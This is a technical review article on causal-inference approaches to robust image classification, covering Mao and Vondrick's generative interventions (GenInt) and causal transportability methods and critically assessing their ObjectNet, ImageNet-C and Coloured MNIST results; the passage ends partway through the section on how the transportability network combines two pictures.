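# Carl Vondrick's causal approach to robust visual recognition: generative interventions and transportability

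## Why do image classifiers fail in new settings, and what can causal inference add?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "broom" or "ladle". Neural networks learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs, the best known of which is ImageNet. They do well on new photographs from the same source, but much worse when the objects appear against different backgrounds or at different angles. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Chengzhi Mao, the first author of both papers discussed here, treat this failure as a problem of causal inference, which is the study of what would happen if someone changed something, rather than what one observes without changing it.

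*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) opens with a picture of a broom for which a strong ImageNet classifier's top answer was "ladle". A heat map of the image regions that counted most toward that answer highlighted the hand holding the broom. Ladles in photographs often have a hand around them, so a hand is decent evidence of a ladle, although it has nothing to do with what makes something a ladle. The same classifier mistook a tray for a television and a shoe for a shovel.

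GenInt, which the team presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021, trains classifiers on images whose nuisance factors a generative model has randomized. A nuisance factor, usually background or viewpoint, changes how an image looks without changing what the object is. Elias Bareinboim, who had worked out much of the relevant theory with Judea Pearl, joined for the second paper, *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022). Its method leaves the training images as they are and averages a classifier's predictions over the contexts of other images.

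### Why standard training picks up the background

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the network f with the smallest average error on the training data, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The theory behind ERM gives a bound on how much worse the network can do on new data, provided they come from the same distribution as the training data. It offers no such guarantee for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different setting.

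That average does not separate the features that make a broom a broom from the features that happen to accompany brooms. The standard illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then reduce its training error with a "simple cheat", labeling green images as cows and beige images as camels. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation, an association between an image feature and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Computer Vision*, from Applied Causal Inference, gives the example of a dog breeder's web address printed in the corner of a photograph. If enough pictures of one breed come from that breeder, the watermark predicts the breed very well in the training data but doesn't help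 with pictures from anyone else. The same problem occurs in medical imaging, where *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites work on models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays that relied on where the X-ray came from instead of on the state of the lungs.

A classifier can score well in training by using only the background, then fail when the backgrounds change. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of brooms and ladles, with 95% of the brooms in hallways and 95% of the ladles in kitchens, and the rest swapped. A classifier that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time. If each object appears equally often in both settings, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. If 95% of the brooms are in kitchens and 95% of the ladles are in hallways, its accuracy falls to 5%.

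Now suppose a second classifier looks only at shape and is right 90% of the time in all three settings. ERM selects the first because it is right on 95% of the training images. Letting the network use both cues doesn't help. If the two cues err independently, they disagree in 14% of the training images, and the background is right in about two thirds of those, so the best rule on the training data is to follow the background whenever the cues conflict. More data from the same source wouldn't change this rule, because the network is trained to be accurate on that source rather than across settings.

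Mao and colleagues tested classifiers on a version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own background colours during training. An ERM classifier scored 99.45% when the colours and digits were paired as in training, but 8.3% when the pairing changed, slightly worse than picking a digit at random.

Accuracy on familiar data can't reveal the problem, because the background classifier scores higher there. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) adds that even when a model's performance drops, it is hard to tell which spurious features the model used unless those features are labelled in the data. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) reviews studies that find such shortcuts in newer vision transformers as well as in older convolutional networks, though in different forms. There is also no obvious part of the network to repair. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in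 Deep Networks* (2025) reports experiments in which the effect was spread over all layers, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the genuine one.

### ObjectNet, and what "robust" can mean

Measuring how much classifiers rely on such regularities in ordinary photographs requires a test set that lacks them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built one, called *ObjectNet*. They paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly chose the room (from four), the camera viewpoint (from three) and the object's rotation (from 50). An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. Checks removed about half of the pictures, leaving 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting any model on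 its images.

Six well-known ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Background, rotation and viewpoint explain much of the drop. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints, and it mostly returned to ImageNet levels when Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable conditions. The objects are generally easy to see, since most are centred and unobstructed, and seven human annotators scored about 95% in a preliminary check. Barbu and colleagues also made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of a network on its images. Sixteen examples per category raised accuracy on the shared categories from 29% to 45%, a small gain compared with those on other datasets.

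ObjectNet does not remove every spurious correlation. Its creators acknowledge that some objects are still more likely than others to be in someone's hand, the same cue that led the classifier to mistake the broom for a ladle.

ObjectNet tests robustness to natural changes of setting, using ordinary photographs taken in new circumstances. The term "robustness" is also used for two other properties. Robustness to image corruptions concerns damage to the picture itself, such as blur, snow or compression. The benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Robustness to adversarial perturbations concerns changes too small for a person to notice, which an attacker computes to make the classifier fail. Improving one kind of robustness does not necessarily improve another. In the 2021 paper's comparisons, training a small network (ResNet-18) on images with altered textures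 lowered its corruption error from 87.2 to 80.8, on a scale where an early network scores 100, but also lowered its ObjectNet accuracy from 20.5% to 18.4%.

The 2021 paper tests natural changes and corruptions, while the 2022 paper tests only changes of setting, including swapped backgrounds, sketches and artistic renditions. Neither tests adversarial perturbations, so their results don't show whether the methods withstand deliberate attacks.

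### Observing and intervening

Causal inference lets us say exactly what is wrong with the background classifier. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows stand for direct influence. The analyst has to supply the graph. Pearl and Bareinboim stress in *External Validity* (2014) that no amount of non-experimental data yields causal assumptions by itself. Leaving out an arrow is also a substantive assumption, because it means that one variable has no direct influence on another.

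In the 2021 paper's graph, X is the image and Y is its label. An arrow runs from X to Y because, as the 2022 paper explains, a person looks at the picture and then labels it. The object's own features F and the nuisance factors Z both affect the image. A confounder C, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither causes the other, influences both Z and the label. For ordinary photographs, C is a loosely defined set of habits and circumstances, such as where people keep ladles and when they take pictures. For Coloured MNIST, C is the people who made the dataset and decided which digit got which colour.

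Image X and label Y are therefore connected both by the arrow X → Y and by the path X ← Z ← C → Y. Pearl calls the second a back-door path because it enters X through an incoming arrow. Such paths carry the spurious part of an association. A classifier that estimates P(Y|X), the probability of label Y among images observed to be X, learns the causal and spurious parts together, without distinguishing them.

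The do-operator separates the causal effect of image X on label Y from the association created by the back-door path. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X, which breaks the back-door path. The remaining association is the causal effect P(Y|do(X)), the probability of label Y if the image were set to X. A randomized medical trial does this physically, since a coin toss decides who gets the drug, rather than the patient's circumstances.

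If someone has recorded the confounder, no experiment is necessary. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give the condition: find a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X itself influences. If C is such a set, then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c).

This is the back-door adjustment formula. It differs from ordinary conditioning, P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c|x), only in that it weights each context c by how common it is overall rather than how common it is among images like x.

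Suppose X is a single feature, whether a hand is visible, and C is the room. Half the photographs come from kitchens, where 90% show a hand and 90% show a ladle. The other half come from hallways, where 10% show a hand and 10% show a ladle. Within each type of room, hands and ladles appear independently. Since 90% of the pictures with a hand come from kitchens, P(ladle|hand) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Adjusting for the room gives P(ladle|do(hand)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This equals the overall share of pictures with a ladle, so adding a hand to a picture has no effect on the label.

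The calculation required knowing the room in each photograph. Image datasets usually contain only pictures and labels, so neither P(y|x,c) nor P(c) is available. Annotators could record the hands and rooms at considerable cost, but they would miss any confounders they hadn't thought of.

### What the data can settle, and what carries over

When the common cause C is unobserved, no formula can recover the causal effect from P(x,y) alone, and collecting more images would not change that. The effect is not identifiable. A causal quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data and the assumed graph, which means that any two fully specified models that fit the graph and generate the same data must agree on it. The hand example shows how two such models can disagree. In a second version of that example, rooms play no part and the visible hand itself influences the person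 who writes the label, so that 82% of pictures with a hand, and 18% of those without, are labeled "ladle". Both versions produce the same statistics for hands and labels, yet P(ladle|do(hand)) is 0.5 in the first and 0.82 in the second.

Transportability is the matching question about new settings: is a quantity computable for a new setting from data gathered in another, given what is assumed to stay the same? Pearl and Bareinboim introduce it with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment's effect at each age is the same in both cities, one can take the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and reweight them by New York's ages:

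P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z),

where z is age and the star marks New York. Suppose instead that the trial recorded language skills, which are only a stand-in for age. If the cities differ in skills merely because New Yorkers acquire them earlier, while the ages are the same, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands and reweighting would spoil it. If the gap in skills reflects a gap in ages, it does not apply as it stands. The recorded figures could look the same either way, so the analyst must know where the difference comes from.

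Selection diagrams record that knowledge as causal graphs with an extra node S, the selection node, which points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the settings. The analyst assumes that every variable without an arrow from S has the same mechanism in both. The most important special case for images is when S points only at X. The causal effect of X on Y is then the same in both settings, because do(x) cuts every arrow into X, including the one from S.

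Mao and colleagues treat image recognition as an example of this case. They assume that a new setting changes how images come about, but not the underlying concepts or how people label the images. P(Y|do(X)) is then the same in both settings, while P(Y|X) generally is not. In the hand example, moving to a place where hands appear in 90% of hallway pictures and 10% of kitchen pictures lowers P(ladle|hand) from 0.82 to 0.18, but P(ladle|do(hand)) stays at 0.5.

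However, a stable classifier may not be the most accurate one. In that new place, a visible hand is good evidence of a broom, but a classifier built on the causal effect ignores it. In the earlier example, giving up the background would have lowered accuracy in the original setting by five points. The causal effect is a sensible target when we don't know how the new setting will differ, but we can often do better if we do know.

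The image problem also differs from the one in the medical theory. Pearl and Bareinboim start with an experiment in the first city, so they know the causal effect there and ask whether it transfers to another city. Nobody has run such an experiment for photographs. The causal effect would transfer to new settings, but it is not identifiable in the setting where the data come from.

Knowing which environment each training image came from can help. *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses data from several known environments to look for a representation, the vector of features that a network computes from an image, on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. This requires spurious correlations that vary between the environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains for text classification. Photographs from the internet rarely come with reliable environment labels,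 and neither of Vondrick's papers uses them.

Vondrick's work deals with the unobserved confounder C in two ways. The 2021 paper uses a generative model to vary backgrounds and viewpoints in the same way for every category. To the extent that this removes C's influence on those nuisance factors, ordinary training on P(Y|X) estimates P(Y|do(X)). The 2022 paper leaves the data unchanged but makes assumptions about the representation, chiefly that it preserves the features a human labeller uses and that a second input can supply the spurious ones. Under these assumptions, the causal effect can be computed from images and labels alone.

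## How do generative interventions work, and how much do they help?

In the 2021 causal graph, an unobserved confounder C affects both an image's nuisance factors Z and its label Y. GenInt is meant to cut the arrow from C to Z, so that the background and viewpoint are random. A photographer could do this by photographing each object in a randomly chosen room. Mao and colleagues instead use an image generator, which takes far less work but is effective only to the extent that it changes the same things in every category.

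### Steering an image generator

The generator is BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on ImageNet. A GAN is made by training two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs. BigGAN takes a category y and a vector of random noise h₀ and computes an image x = G(h₀, y), so "broom" with new noise gives an image of a different broom.

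Plain samples from BigGAN don't remove any bias, because BigGAN is trained to match the joint distribution of images and labels in ImageNet. If most ImageNet brooms are in hallways, most generated brooms will be too. BigGAN draws its noise from the same distribution for every category, so the bias is in the generator, which turns the same noise into different surroundings depending on the category.

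To change the surroundings deliberately, Mao and colleagues use a technique from Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*. It feeds many noise vectors through BigGAN, records the activations at an early layer, and finds their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Linear regression then translates each direction into a change to the noise vector. One direction might rotate the object, another zoom in, and another alter the background. GenInt makes each new training image as follows:

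1. Choose a category and draw a noise vector.
2. Take a step of random size along directions chosen from the 60 leading principal components.
3. Use the regression to find the noise vector that matches the shifted activations.
4. Run BigGAN on that vector and the original category, which becomes the image's label.

Mao and colleagues used the same range of step sizes for every category. They set it by eye, looking at a subset of categories and stopping where the pictures no longer seemed realistic. The range runs from −3 to 3 for the first direction and from −12 to 12 for the fortieth.

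Random steps weaken a spurious correlation but don't remove it. Suppose one number describes the background, and BigGAN puts brooms at 1 and ladles at −1. A classifier that uses only this number is always right. Adding a random step between −3 and 3 spreads the brooms over −2 to 4 and the ladles over −4 to 2. The best background-only classifier is then right 67% of the time. With steps between −9 and 9, it is right 56% of the time.

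Even this assumes that a step has the same effect on brooms and ladles. The assumption looks reasonable for large geometric changes, because Härkönen and colleagues found that their sixth component was zoom in every category they tried. Later components were less consistent, and a direction that made pictures bluer could correspond to winter in one category and night in another. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) adds that biases in the training data can couple transformations, so that changing one property also changes another.

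A more serious problem appears in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019), where the same step in BigGAN that turned red sports cars blue left fire trucks red. The paper suggests this is because sports cars come in many colours in the training data, while fire trucks almost always come in one. If so, steering works worst for categories that nearly always appear with the same nuisance factor, which are the categories where it would be most useful to GenInt.

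### Carrying the changes to real photographs

The training data includes real photographs as well as generated images, and Mao and colleagues wanted to alter the photographs too. They first tried to find the noise vector that would make BigGAN reproduce each photograph, but the reproductions were too inaccurate. They then used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the colours and textures of another while keeping the first picture's layout. A steered BigGAN image supplies the style, and the photograph supplies the content and the label. In one example, a steered picture of a bagel on a white background whitens the background of a photograph of a hook. Style transfer mostly changes background and texture, and it can't rotate the object.

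The training loss combines three sets of images:

L = Lₑ(φ(X), Y) + λ₁ Lₑ(φ(X_int), Y′) + λ₂ Lₑ(φ(X_itr), Y″).

Here φ is the classifier, Lₑ is the cross-entropy loss, X is the original photographs, X_int is the steered BigGAN images, and X_itr is the repainted photographs, each with its labels. The original photographs keep a weight of 1, so training still includes their spurious correlations. In the basic version for ResNet-18, λ₁ is 0.05 and λ₂ is 0, so the steered images are a small correction to ordinary training. With style transfer, λ₂ is 1 for ResNet-18 and 0.2 for ResNet-152, a much deeper network of the same family.

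### What the theorem guarantees

Since steering reaches only some nuisance factors, it can't give the exact causal effect. Mao and colleagues derive a bound instead. The derivation takes the back-door adjustment formula and splits P(c) into P(x,c) and the remainder:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(x,c) + Σ_c P(y|x,c) [P(c) − P(x,c)].

The first sum equals P(y,x). In the second, P(y|x,c) is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 1 − P(x). The same steps under an intervention z give

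P(y,x|z) ≤ P(y|do(x)) ≤ P(y,x|z) + 1 − P(x|z).

This interval has width 1 − P(x|z), so an intervention with a larger P(x|z) gives a tighter bound. Mao and colleagues choose their settings to make P(x|z) as large as possible.

P(x|z) is too small for the bounds to single out one category. In Mao and colleagues' search over settings, the best value of log P(x|z) was −5.162. Taken literally as a natural logarithm, this makes P(x|z) about 0.006 and the interval about 0.994 wide, which is almost the full range a probability can take. To single out a category, its lower bound must exceed every other category's upper bound. The lower bound is at most P(x|z) and the upper bounds are at least 1 − P(x|z), so P(x|z) must exceed one half. No realistic generator gives a particular photograph a probability close to that.

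However, the estimate is a feature-similarity score rather than a true probability. Mao and colleagues pass ImageNet validation photographs and generated images through a trained ResNet-18, and score how closely each photograph's features match those of the nearest generated images. They also set the probability of every generated image given z to 1 because the generator is deterministic, but thousands of alternative images can't all have probability 1. The score can be used to rank interventions, but not to establish that a classifier is causal.

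The score also measures similarity to ImageNet, whose validation photographs share the biases of its training photographs. A generator that reproduced ImageNet exactly would score very well while keeping every spurious correlation. Any independence from C has to come from using the same steps in all categories, which the score doesn't measure.

Settings with higher scores did have higher accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on generated images alone at four strengths of steering. From no steering to strong steering, the score rose from −5.30 to −5.11, ImageNet accuracy from 17% to 40%, and ObjectNet accuracy from 2% to 6%. However, stronger steering also began from more noise vectors per category (50 for weak, 500 for medium and 1,000 for strong), with 2,000 finished images in each case. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of starting points.

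The supplement proves a stronger result for linear models. Suppose Y = a₁C + bX + noise, and a randomized nuisance factor Zᵢ changes X by a₅ per unit. Regressing Y on Zᵢ gives a₅b, regressing X on Zᵢ gives a₅, and their ratio is the causal effect b, even if other nuisance factors remain confounded. Economists call this the instrumental-variable method. GenInt instead trains a classifier on images and labels in the usual way, without computing this ratio. In the linear model, that approach would leave the estimate of b biased by the remaining confounding.

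### Coloured digits

The cleanest test is Coloured MNIST, because the experimenters know the confounder, which is background colour. They gave each of the ten digits two background colours in training and broke the pairing in the test. Mao and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short vectors and rebuild them, as the generator. They steered it along two principal directions and trained the classifier only on the images it generated.

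| Training method | Accuracy, colours as in training | Accuracy, pairing broken |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.5% | 8.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 87.3% | 18.5% |
| Unsteered generator | 59.9% | 11.3% |
| Steered generator | 58.5% | 29.6% |

Unsteered samples had the same colours as the training data, and the classifier trained on them did little better than guessing. Steering produced new colours and raised accuracy by 18 points, to 29.6%. This is good evidence that steering helps in a way that plain sampling does not. But 29.6% is still poor for a task this easy, and the transportability method later scored higher.

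The comparison with invariant risk minimization (IRM) is less informative. To find a representation Φ that suits one classifier in every environment e, the practical version minimizes

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where Rᵉ is the error in environment e. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the classifier would reduce the error in any environment. In the original two-class experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. ERM scored 17.1% and IRM 66.9%, where random errors in the labels capped any shape-based classifier at 75%.

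IRM can exploit that difference between 80% and 90%, but sometimes fails to. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports tests on digits with two colours per label, with the data divided into environments in two different ways. IRM never beat ERM, while removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives simple cases where the practical version of IRM does worse than ERM. GenInt's 11-point lead over IRM is therefore weak evidence for GenInt.

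### The nine-point gain on ObjectNet

The headline result on real photographs is 39.38% on ObjectNet with ResNet-152, against a published figure of 30.00% for ordinary training. Mao and colleagues also ran the comparisons with added augmentation, meaning random rotations and colour changes on top of the standard crops and flips. These are the top-1 accuracies:

| Training method | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, added | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, added |
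|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.48% | 24.42% | 30.00% | 37.43% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 18.39% | 22.81% | 31.64% | 36.17% |
| Mixup | 19.12% | 24.05% | 34.27% | 38.61% |
| Unsteered BigGAN images | 20.63% | 23.72% | 33.17% | 36.37% |
| GenInt | 22.07% | 25.71% | 34.47% | 39.21% |
| GenInt with style transfer | 22.34% | 27.03% | 34.69% | 39.38% |

The 9.38-point gain is the difference between GenInt with added augmentation and a baseline without it. With the same augmentation, the baseline reaches 37.43%, 1.95 points below GenInt. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and is not a causal method, comes within 0.77 points of GenInt.

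The baseline also trained for less time than the other methods. Because training ResNet-152 takes a lot of compute, Mao and colleagues trained the baseline once and fine-tuned every other method from it for 40 more epochs (passes through the data). Some of the 1.95 points may therefore come from longer training. Mixup also got the 40 extra epochs, so it is a fairer comparison than the baseline.

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for these results. The shared categories contain roughly 18,000 ObjectNet photographs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The 0.77-point lead over Mixup is therefore only weak evidence that generative interventions work better.

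The ResNet-18 results are more convincing. The basic GenInt model trained for the same 90 epochs as the models it was compared with and beat the baseline by 1.6 points with standard augmentation. Mao and colleagues also varied the batch size and λ₁, and all six settings beat the baseline, by 1.2 to 2.0 points. These aren't repeated runs of one setting, but a gain that appears in all six is probably real, though much smaller than nine points.

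It is less clear that steering produces the gain. In the ResNet-18 ablation with added augmentation, training on original photographs plus steered BigGAN images gives 25.71% accuracy, compared with 27.02% for original plus repainted photographs and 27.03% for all three. Adding only the repainted photographs therefore gives nearly the whole gain, although style transfer can't change the viewpoint. The ablation doesn't include photographs repainted in the style of unsteered images, which would show whether steering matters here or any varied set of styles would do. The choice of styles does seem to matter, since Stylized ImageNet also repaints photographs but lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on ObjectNet.

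The comparison with unsteered BigGAN images has a similar gap, because the two rows of the table differ in truncation as well as steering. BigGAN's truncation setting limits how extreme the noise can be, and lower values give cleaner but more uniform pictures. The unsteered baseline uses 0.2 and GenInt uses 1. Mao and colleagues chose the low value for the baseline because Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, had found that only low-truncation images helped when added to real ones.

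### Corruptions, familiar photographs and generated images alone

GenInt's largest gains are on ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the benchmark's score, which adds up a network's errors over the five strengths of each corruption, divides by AlexNet's total, and averages over the corruptions. AlexNet, an early network, therefore scores 100, and lower is better. GenInt with style transfer lowers the score from 87.16 to 74.68 for ResNet-18 and from 69.27 to 61.70 for ResNet-152. The best competing method, Stylized ImageNet, reaches 80.83 and 64.19. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 84.7 for an ordinary ResNet-18, which would reduce GenInt's gain on that network from 12.5 points to 10.

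The classifier may have improved because repainting photographs varies their texture and so teaches it to rely less on fine texture. This explanation is simpler than Mao and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier has learned causal features, and it fits the pattern of gains at least as well. Noise and pixelation damage fine texture but have little to do with where objects are usually found. On ResNet-18, the error falls by 22 points or more for all three kinds of noise and by about 26 for pixelation, but by only 2.5 for fog and about 4 for contrast.

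GenInt does not reduce accuracy on familiar photographs. With style transfer, it raises ImageNet accuracy from 68.82% to 70.25% for ResNet-18 and from 78.57% to 79.59% for ResNet-152. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set built to resemble the original. On the variant whose sampling is closest to ImageNet's, accuracy rises by 1.2 points for ResNet-18 and 0.3 points for ResNet-152.

The increase in ImageNet accuracy is useful in practice but slightly hard to reconcile with the causal account. A classifier that stopped using ImageNet's spurious correlations should lose some accuracy on ImageNet, where those correlations still hold. The increase suggests that GenInt acts at least partly as ordinary data augmentation, which helps by adding variety. Both effects could be present, with the gain from variety outweighing the accuracy lost by no longer relying on the background.

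Ravuri and Vinyals devised a test of how much of ImageNet a generator captures, in which a classifier trains only on generated images and is tested on real photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on BigGAN images reached 39.07% accuracy at truncation 1 and 42.65% at truncation 1.5, the best setting. Training on real data gave 73.09%. Steering raises accuracy at truncation 1 to 45.06%.

Variety matters a great deal, since raising truncation from 0.5 to 1 lifts accuracy from 15.66% to 39.07% without any steering. But accuracy peaks at truncation 1.5 and falls to 40.98% at 2, so steering adds a kind of variety that more extreme noise does not. Better generators raise accuracy further. Unsteered samples from the GAN in *LOGAN* (2019) gave 47.86%, and those from VQ-VAE-2, a different type of model from the same year, gave 54.83%. The diffusion model in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet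 Classification* (2023) reached 69.24%. Steering can't help with categories that the generator never learned. With BigGAN images, for example, accuracy on balloons and paddlewheels was zero.

### Does the classifier stop using the background?

Accuracy is indirect evidence, so Mao and colleagues also tried to measure the bias itself. They trained a network to recover the steps along 55 of the 60 leading directions from a steered BigGAN image. They then ran it on real photographs and trained a second network to predict the category from the recovered steps alone. The second network did up to eight times better than chance on ImageNet, but the correlation between steps and category disappeared on GenInt's images.

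The ImageNet half of this test supports the causal graph, because Mao and colleagues infer that C exists from the correlation between nuisance factors and labels. This inference depends on the first network recovering only nuisance factors. They checked that its outputs did not reveal the category of generated images, but the steps used to make those images were random by design. On real photographs, the network might give a long, thin object the same output as a stretched one, and that output would then contain information about the object's shape.

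The GenInt half is close to circular because it measures bias along the same GAN directions that the method randomizes. It confirms that the randomization worked along those directions, but it provides little evidence about nuisance factors that BigGAN's leading directions don't control, which may include a hand around a broom handle.

The remaining evidence comes from heat maps like the one of the broom mistaken for a ladle, which Mao and colleagues made with GradCAM. With GenInt's classifier, the heat moves from the hand to the broom, and the classifier names the object correctly. The main figure shows eight such photographs, and the supplement adds more. These are selected examples, and Mao and colleagues don't report how often the heat falls on the object across ObjectNet. A more direct test on photographs would keep the object fixed, swap the background and record how often the answer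 changes, but the 2021 experiments don't include one.

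## How does the transportability method work, and how much does it help?

Unlike GenInt, which changes the training pictures, the transportability method changes how the classifier makes predictions. It combines the object in a test picture with the backgrounds and textures of many training pictures, makes a prediction for each combination, and averages the predictions. A new causal graph justifies this procedure.

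### A different common cause

In the 2021 graph, the confounder C was a set of habits and circumstances that tied backgrounds to labels. In the 2022 graph, the unobserved common cause is the "concept vector" U_XY, which stands for whatever produces both the object's core features and its label. For a waterbird, Mao and colleagues suggest, it might encode flippers and wings. A separate variable U_X holds nuisance factors such as the background. Two mechanisms produce the data:

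X ← f_X(U_X, U_XY) and Y ← f_Y(X, U_XY).

Here f_X generates the image and f_Y represents the person who labels it. The spurious correlation arises in f_X, which usually generates waterbirds on water in the training data. As before, the selection node S points only to X, because a new setting may change f_X and the distribution of U_X but nothing else.

Many researchers would reverse the causal arrow from image to label. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) argues that a real cow causes the pixels in its photograph, not the reverse. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this a dominant view of digit recognition, and also describes a third position, in which hidden variables cause both image and label. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) takes that third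 position even for pictures labelled by hand, arguing that the labeller infers a concept from the picture and that the concept determines the label.

Much of this disagreement is about what Y stands for. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) separates the true class, which causes the image's features, from the label that a person assigns after looking at them. Mao and colleagues mean the assigned label, so their arrow from image to label is reasonable for ordinary photographs.

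The assumption that the image causes the label fits two of the method's test sets, Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, less well. Their makers knew each label before they added the background, so the finished image had no effect on it. If Y is that label, P(Y|do(X)) equals P(Y), which is the same for every image and cannot be used to classify them. The causal effect makes sense here only if Y is the label a person would give on seeing the finished image.

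That reading may also remove the confounding. If the labeller uses only the picture, the concept affects the label only through the picture, and the path X ← U_XY → Y disappears. P(Y|X) would then be the same in every setting, and ERM would fail because the training data contain too few unusual combinations, not because of confounding. Mao and colleagues say that the labeller has a conceptual understanding of waterbirds, but a general understanding is the same for every picture, so it can't create a correlation with particular ones. Confounding requires the labeller to know something about the particular bird that the picture doesn't show.

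### What the graph implies

Mao and colleagues derive three propositions from the graph.

The association P(Y|X) does not transport, as in the earlier example of hands and ladles. Once we condition on the image, the setting S carries information about the concept, and so about the label. The proposition states that P*(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X), although the graph implies only that the two can differ.

The causal effect P(Y|do(X)) does transport. Writing u for the concept vector,

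P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u),

and both factors are the same in the two settings by assumption. This includes P(u), the mix of concepts. One of the test sets, ImageNet-Rendition, covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so its mix is clearly different.

Finally, P(Y|do(X)) is not identifiable from images and labels alone, so computing it requires further assumptions.

### Three assumptions and a formula

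The *decomposition* assumption is that each image can be split into causal factors Z and spurious factors W. W contains low-level signals, such as patches of blue water or the texture of feathers, which may share an unobserved cause with the label Y. Z contains features refined from these signals, something like "waterbird shape", which the labeller uses. The causal graph is therefore W → Z → Y. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong claim about how images arise and may not hold everywhere.

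*Sufficient representation* requires the representation R to keep all the information about Z, so that two images with different causal factors never get the same r. The theorem takes R as given. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim later applied transportability theory to representations themselves in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*.

In *selective prediction*, a network receives the representation r of one picture, x = (z,w), and a second picture, x′ = (z′,w′). It must output P(y|z,w′), the true probability of label y given the first picture's object and the second picture's spurious factors.

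The derivation then takes four steps:

1. By decomposition, P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(z,w)).
2. Once z is fixed, w has no other causal route to the label, so this equals P(y|do(z)).
3. W blocks every back-door path from Z to Y, so back-door adjustment gives Σ_w′ P(y|z,w′) P(w′).
4. By the other two assumptions, the network can supply P(y|z,w′), which gives Σ_x′ P̂(y|r,x′) P(x′).

The hat marks a network's estimate. Step 4 holds for any r that the representation might produce for x, so one can average over r:

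P(y|do(x)) = Σ_r P̂(r|x) Σ_x′ P̂(y|r,x′) P(x′).

The 2022 formula looks almost exactly like front-door adjustment, a standard way to handle an unobserved confounder. Front-door adjustment requires a mediator M that carries the whole effect of X on Y. M must share no unobserved cause with X, and X must block every back-door path from M to Y. The causal effect is then Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|m,x′) P(x′), which is the 2022 formula with M in place of R. Mao and colleagues say that R is not quite a mediator because it acts as a proxy for both X and Z. A person who labels a picture never sees R, so the picture's effect reaches the label through Z instead. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses front-door adjustment directly, with the picture's semantic content as the mediator, and *Bridge* (2026) still builds on the same formula.

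The weak point is step 3, which uses P(y|z,w′) for every pairing of shape and surroundings, including pairings that may not appear in the training data. Mao and colleagues describe Z as a direct function of W. If that is strictly true, each w′ comes with exactly one z, and the data contain no mismatched pairs. In Coloured MNIST, each digit has only two background colours in training, so the data don't show how people would label it on another digit's colours. Selective prediction assumes that the network extrapolates correctly to such cases. The theorem therefore replaces an unobserved confounder with this assumption, which the training data can't verify.

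### How the network combines two pictures

The representation comes from either an existing network, which needs no retraining, or a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network GenInt used to generate coloured digits. Some of the existing networks are self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels. They were trained to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures.

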